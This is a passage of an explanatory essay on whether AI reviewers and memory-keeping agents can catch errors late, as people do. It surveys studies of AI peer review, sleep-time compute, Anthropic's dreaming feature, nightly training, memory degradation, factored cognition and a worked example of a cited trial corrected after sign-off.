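People and AI models often raise different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 comments from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. An AI reviewer made 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI comments raised issues that no human had. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their points, while pairs of humans shared only 3%. Someone who already has an AI review would therefore probably learn more from a person than from a second AI model.

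The scientists rated GPT-5.2 above the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined score for correctness, importance and evidence. But the AI reviewers were limited to five comments, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and a short list makes it easier to include only the strongest points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect comments than the best human reviewers.

AI reviews are cheap to produce, at about 30 cents a paper for GPT-5.5 in Litvak's test, but people need time to judge the comments. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per comment. At that rate, an expert would need a full working day to judge the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on an average paper. Judging only whether each comment was right would be quicker, since the scientists also rated its importance and evidence.

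No published experiment appears to have given people and current AI models the same seeded errors and recorded the time and cost of both. Song left out human reviewers because of the expense. A fair comparison would count false alarms from both the people and the AI model, and would include the time people spend sorting the model's comments in the cost of its review.

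## AI agents that keep memory and return to earlier work

A person who reopens an output after a week can use what has happened since the last review, but a model in a fresh session can't. Developers of agents that revisit earlier work try to give models this ability. Their software saves notes or transcripts between sessions and has the model reread them on a schedule or when a new event occurs.

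### A proposal for background thought

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that language models, unlike people, learn nothing lasting from their own work, because their weights stay fixed after training, and do nothing between requests. People's minds keep working in the background, so they suddenly recall a forgotten word or worry that the stove is still on. A reviewer's late doubt about a report she has approved looks like the same kind of event.

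Gwern proposed a loop that would give a model something similar:

1. The software picks two items at random from the model's stored memories.
2. The model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, scores the connection for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software stores the best connections, so that later rounds can combine them with other memories.

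The idea relies on good connections being easier to recognise than to produce. Nearly all pairs would yield nothing useful, so the loop would be expensive. Gwern guessed from the human example that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but also suggested that a good answer might cost about 100 times as much. The essay includes sample prompts but does not test the idea.

Gwern wanted to explain why language models had not produced a major breakthrough, but that premise is now out of date. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's checkers accepted, and the attack on HAWK both came from a person working with Claude on a chosen problem, so discoveries do not seem to require background daydreaming. It could still be useful for review. People rarely ask a model about a report that someone approved last month, and a background process could flag a problem in it without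 being asked.

Pairing notes purely at random would be a very slow way to find errors. Suppose an agent has 10,000 stored notes and exactly one pair of them reveals an error. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, possible pairs. At 1,000 random pairs a night, the agent would need about 137 years on average to reach the right one. If it instead compared each of the day's 20 new notes with each of 50 approved reports, it would still make 1,000 comparisons, but they would include the right one on the day the relevant note arrived.

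Gwern is wary of narrowing the search for connections, because the most distant ones may be the most valuable. This concern matters less for review, where one item in each pair is always something a person has approved. Gwern also suggests retrying pairs that once produced nothing useful, because the brain changes in the meantime. If a model's weights and notes haven't changed, a second try would differ from the first only by chance.

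### Systems that work between sessions

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models prepare for questions in advance. A user's documents or code are often available before she asks a question, so the model can read them while the system is idle, work out what she might ask, and write a new version that includes conclusions she is likely to need. It then needs less reasoning to answer her question from the new version. The researchers tested this on maths problems they had split into the facts and the final question.

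Models that prepared before a question arrived needed about a fifth as much reasoning afterward to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school word problems and up to 18% on competition problems. When ten questions used the same preparation, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one question, assuming that text produced while a user waits costs ten times as much as text produced in idle time. When models could reason at length after the question, those without preparation did slightly better on the word problems, possibly because the prepared text contained distractions.

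This system keeps the rewritten material but does not go back to finished work. Lin and colleagues measured whether it answered questions correctly, not whether it found errors in existing documents. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material. It may therefore help less with finding errors after sign-off, since these often survive because nobody has thought of the question that would expose them. Preparation can also introduce a mistake, because the later answer starts from the rewritten version instead of the original.

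Anthropic's dreaming feature, launched in May 2026 and still called a research preview, reviews past sessions. Agents on Anthropic's platform write notes to a memory store as they work, and the store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads the store together with transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. It then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds any patterns it has found. This takes minutes to a few hours. The latest value is usually the best choice for a fact such as a job title, but the later session may be the one with the mistake.

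According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is a scheduled process that can find mistakes that recur across sessions. Developers can let it update the notes automatically or review the changes first. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold once its agents remembered details such as workarounds for particular file types. Completion rates measure how often agents finished a task, not how often the result was correct.

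Dreaming keeps notes for future work but does not revise documents that agents have already delivered. If a dream revealed that an agent had been misreading a certain kind of spreadsheet, someone would still have to go back through the earlier reports. At the same time, Anthropic launched a separate grader that checks an output against written criteria without seeing the agent's reasoning, much like a fresh-session review. The agent then revises its work. Grading and revision improved task success by up to 10 percentage points, but they happen before delivery rather than after a gap.

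Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer whose agents verify documents, which is closer to review. The agents remember common problems from earlier sessions, including some the customer had not thought of. The customer says this made verification 30% faster, but gives no detection rate.

*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes a research system that, after every fixed number of sessions, rewrites only the notes added since the last rewrite and any older notes the agent retrieved in that period. The system would therefore revise an old note about an approved report only if the agent had retrieved it since the last rewrite.

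In all these systems the model's weights stay fixed. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) changed them every night. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, corrects the agent's faulty attempts at the day's tasks and runs the corrected versions to confirm that they work. The agent trains on these, then tries the tasks again. This time the second model finds the earliest bad step in each attempt and replaces only that step, and the agent continues from there by itself. This repeats until the attempt passes or runs out of steps. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts.

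The researchers tested this on four simulated days of tasks for an invented user. They trained the agents on the first three days' tasks and held out the fourth day's for testing. The score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: how much of the task the agent completed, how efficiently it worked, and how well it followed the user's preferences. An agent that completed everything but took twice as many steps as necessary and followed two of three preferences would score 1 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 33 out of 100.

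| Model | Sleep-Time Training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.8 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.0 | 14.0 |

On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the smallest model scored 26.4 with nightly training, compared with 12.8 for the best of three alternatives. Two of the alternatives kept written memories, and the third also trained on feedback. Training the smallest model took about an hour and a half a night on eight data-centre GPUs. These are small models with low scores, so the results may not carry over to the strongest agents.

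Of these systems, Sleep-Time Training comes closest to checking finished work for mistakes, because the second model has to locate the first bad step. But the repairs are used only for training, and the user never receives a corrected version. Liu and colleagues measured task scores, not errors found in work that a user had accepted. The agent also carries its experience forward only in its weights and doesn't reread transcripts from earlier days, so it might learn to stop making a mistake without ever finding the old outputs that contain it.

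None of this work measured how many errors an agent caught in outputs that someone had already approved. *Harness the Memory* (2026), which compares ways to store agents' memories, acknowledges that it did not test whether agents find and repair their own earlier errors over many sessions. Sleep-Time Training would allow a simple experiment. Researchers could deliberately add errors to the previous week's approved outputs, give those outputs to both the newly trained agent and a copy from before the training, and count the errors each one finds.

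### How the systems compare with a returning person

A person may catch an error late because she spent more time on the work, forgot a wrong assumption, came across a chance reminder, received new information, or learned something that changed how she reads. The table shows how far Gwern's proposal and the three main systems reproduce each of these causes.

| Human ingredient | Daydreaming loop (proposal) | Sleep-time compute | Dreaming | Sleep-Time Training |
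|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active time | Yes, in the background | Yes, before the question | Yes, on past sessions | Yes, overnight |
| Forgetting a fixation | Partly, by taking each pair separately | No, later answers build on earlier conclusions | Partly, if it replaces the mistaken note | Partly, by training on a repaired attempt |
| Chance cues | Yes, from random pairs | No | Some, from comparing many sessions | No |
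| New information | Only if something adds it to memory | No | Yes, from later sessions | Yes, from the day's tasks |
| A changed reviewer | Changed notes, and possibly weights | No | Changed notes, same weights | Changed weights |

Every column includes more active time, so a gain from any of these systems could come from the extra computation alone, just as a person's second look could help only because it adds thinking time. As with a fresh session, the wait itself has no effect, though idle hours are convenient because the user is away and computing may be cheaper. The developers borrowed the language of sleep and dreams from people, but the evidence that sleep helps people solve problems is mixed.

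An agent needs memory to connect today's news with last month's report, but that memory can also preserve a wrong assumption that a fresh session would drop.

### When memory preserves a mistake

Memory helps most when the agent can reopen the original evidence. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that noted a sheep on a hillside. Later, when the agent planned to go back for food, it enlarged the stored image and found that the animal was a wolf. It corrected the note and changed its plan. If it had stored only the word "sheep", it would have had no image to check.

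Later events can also change how an agent explains earlier ones. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent that twice ran out of moves in a simulated household while looking for an apple and a potato. After finding such objects in later tasks, the agent attributed the failures in its notes to the number of moves searching takes. This is a single case, but it resembles what a person might do after a week of related work.

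A note can sound more certain than its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes tests of two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a conversation about a colleague called Alice who had become an administrator. When the same session mentioned that someone had reversed the promotion, both products recorded the reversal. When the session left this out, both recorded that Alice was now in charge of releasing software, and agents later acted on this outdated note. The products couldn't record a correction they never received, but a confident note gives a later agent no reason to check whether the fact is still true.

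An AI agent that repeatedly rewrites its memory can get worse at a task even when all its evidence is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a hidden rule from examples. The model solved all 19 without memory. It then wrote lessons for itself and revised them after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after many repetitions.

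The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten. The puzzles were ones the model could solve without memory, which inflates the first figure but can't explain the later fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also let several models manage their own memories, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete them.

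| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above where it started. The scores show that an agent that keeps going over its own notes can get worse with time, but they come from puzzles, so they don't measure how well an agent would review a report.

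The errors arose when models grouped unrelated puzzles together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In review work, a model might shorten the note "this client's figures are before tax, except for the Irish subsidiary" to "this client's figures are before tax". Early mistakes also seemed to influence later rewrites, because each new version started from the last.

Keeping the raw records avoids much of this. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping a record, deleting it and turning it into a lesson, the agents mostly kept records. Their accuracy was about double that of agents that had to write lessons every round. Agents that could not write lessons did as well as those given the choice. But raw records keep growing, and an agent can't read years of them before each task.

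Anthropic's dreaming feature leaves the old memory store intact by default, so a developer can compare the versions and discard a bad one. An optional setting writes the result into the existing store instead. For approved work, overwriting is a poor choice unless the original records survive elsewhere. A careful agent could also check the work twice, first in a fresh session with only the output and its sources, and then with its notes. A mistaken note would not affect the first check, and the second could use what the agent had learned since.

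### Splitting long thought into short pieces

All of this assumes that a reviewer needs some continuity over time. The opposing argument is that many short, separate pieces of thinking can do the work of one long one, an idea researchers call factored cognition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it as part of a plan for building capable AI systems from many copies of a simpler one. Each piece has to be self-contained, so that someone could solve it without knowing the larger task. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, lists prototype software for splitting a question into smaller ones, which users could then split again.

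If factored cognition works for review, extended deliberation is only a slow way of doing many small checks. A team could split a report into hundreds of questions, such as whether a figure matches its source or whether two paragraphs conflict, and separate model sessions could answer them all in minutes.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a 2018 experiment by Ought in which each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

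The comparison is rough because the volunteers spread their time unevenly and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans also did not have anyone solve the same problems alone under controlled conditions, and they think practice might have improved the results. They conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

On one problem, 41 players worked in a chain for nearly seven hours in total, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand such a large problem and find the bug. Many brief reviews by new people were not a substitute for one thorough review, although new people had found the error in Kempe's proof when they had as long as they liked.

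One participant said that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which could take the whole ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to split off as a separate step because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

A deeper objection is that some understanding develops only when the same mind works on a subject for a long time. Someone who does so for months acquires many small expectations that she could not list, and any of them may alert her when something looks wrong. The pharmacist in the earlier example had not written down her patient's remark about St John's wort because it seemed unimportant, so people working only from her notes would not have known about it. Some ideas also take longer to learn than one short session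 allows, so a newcomer given an expert's notes may not understand enough to use them.

Defenders of factored cognition can reply that a single person's memory is less continuous than it feels. Goldhaber compares returning to a project after a week to a relay between his past, present and future selves. The participant made the same comparison and said that without good notes he had to rediscover what he had already tried. AI models also avoid the experiment's worst constraint, because they can read ten pages in seconds and already have much of the background from training.

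Which side is right probably depends on the kind of error. A separate session can check whether a number matches its source without understanding the rest of the report. It is less likely to notice that a report whose chapters are all accurate answers a different question from the one the client asked, unless someone specifically asks it to check for that. Christiano accepts that splitting up the work cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he claims it might come close enough. The relay experiment is too small and too early to rule that out.

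### When a cited source changes after sign-off

Suppose that on 2 March a charity approves an AI-written report recommending a reading programme. The programme costs $240 per pupil, and a published trial found that it raised reading scores by 0.30 standard deviations. Each 0.1 of improvement therefore costs $80, below the charity's limit of $100. On 20 April the researchers publish a correction because a coding mistake had doubled the effect, which was really 0.15. Each 0.1 of improvement now costs $160, so the programme no longer qualifies.

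A revisiting agent could catch this if, at sign-off, it had saved the approved report, a copy of the passage it relied on, and a record linking the trial to the figure of 0.30, the figure to the cost calculation, and the calculation to the recommendation. When the correction appeared, the agent would follow these links to find which conclusion depends on the trial. It would then open the original report, redo the calculation and send both versions to the charity's reviewer.

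A note that said only "the reading programme is good value" would not mention the trial, so the agent would have no reason to connect the correction with the report. Even if it made the connection, the note's confident wording might lead it to treat the correction as minor. The agent could avoid that by giving the calculation to a fresh session that sees the report and the correction but not the note. It could then use its memory to find other documents that relied on the same figure, such as next year's budget, which the fresh session couldn't do.

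What prompts the agent to recheck a report also matters. If the charity has 200 approved reports with 30 sources each, the agent has 6,000 citations to watch. If one source in a thousand is corrected each year, the agent will have about six corrections a year to follow up. Rereading all 200 reports every night would mean 73,000 rereadings a year, and comparing them with saved copies of their sources would never reveal this error, because the report agrees with the old version of the trial.

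As in the supplier's invoice example, the new information reveals the error, and waiting alone would not. Ordinary software could watch for the correction, and the model's role is to work out what the correction implies.

Reopening the calculation might also expose something the first reviewer missed. Perhaps the $240 leaves out the cost of training the tutors. The correction is unrelated to that omission, but it gives someone a reason to reread the same few lines. The agent should still leave the decision to the reviewer, because if it changed the approved report by itself, her name would be on figures she had never seen.
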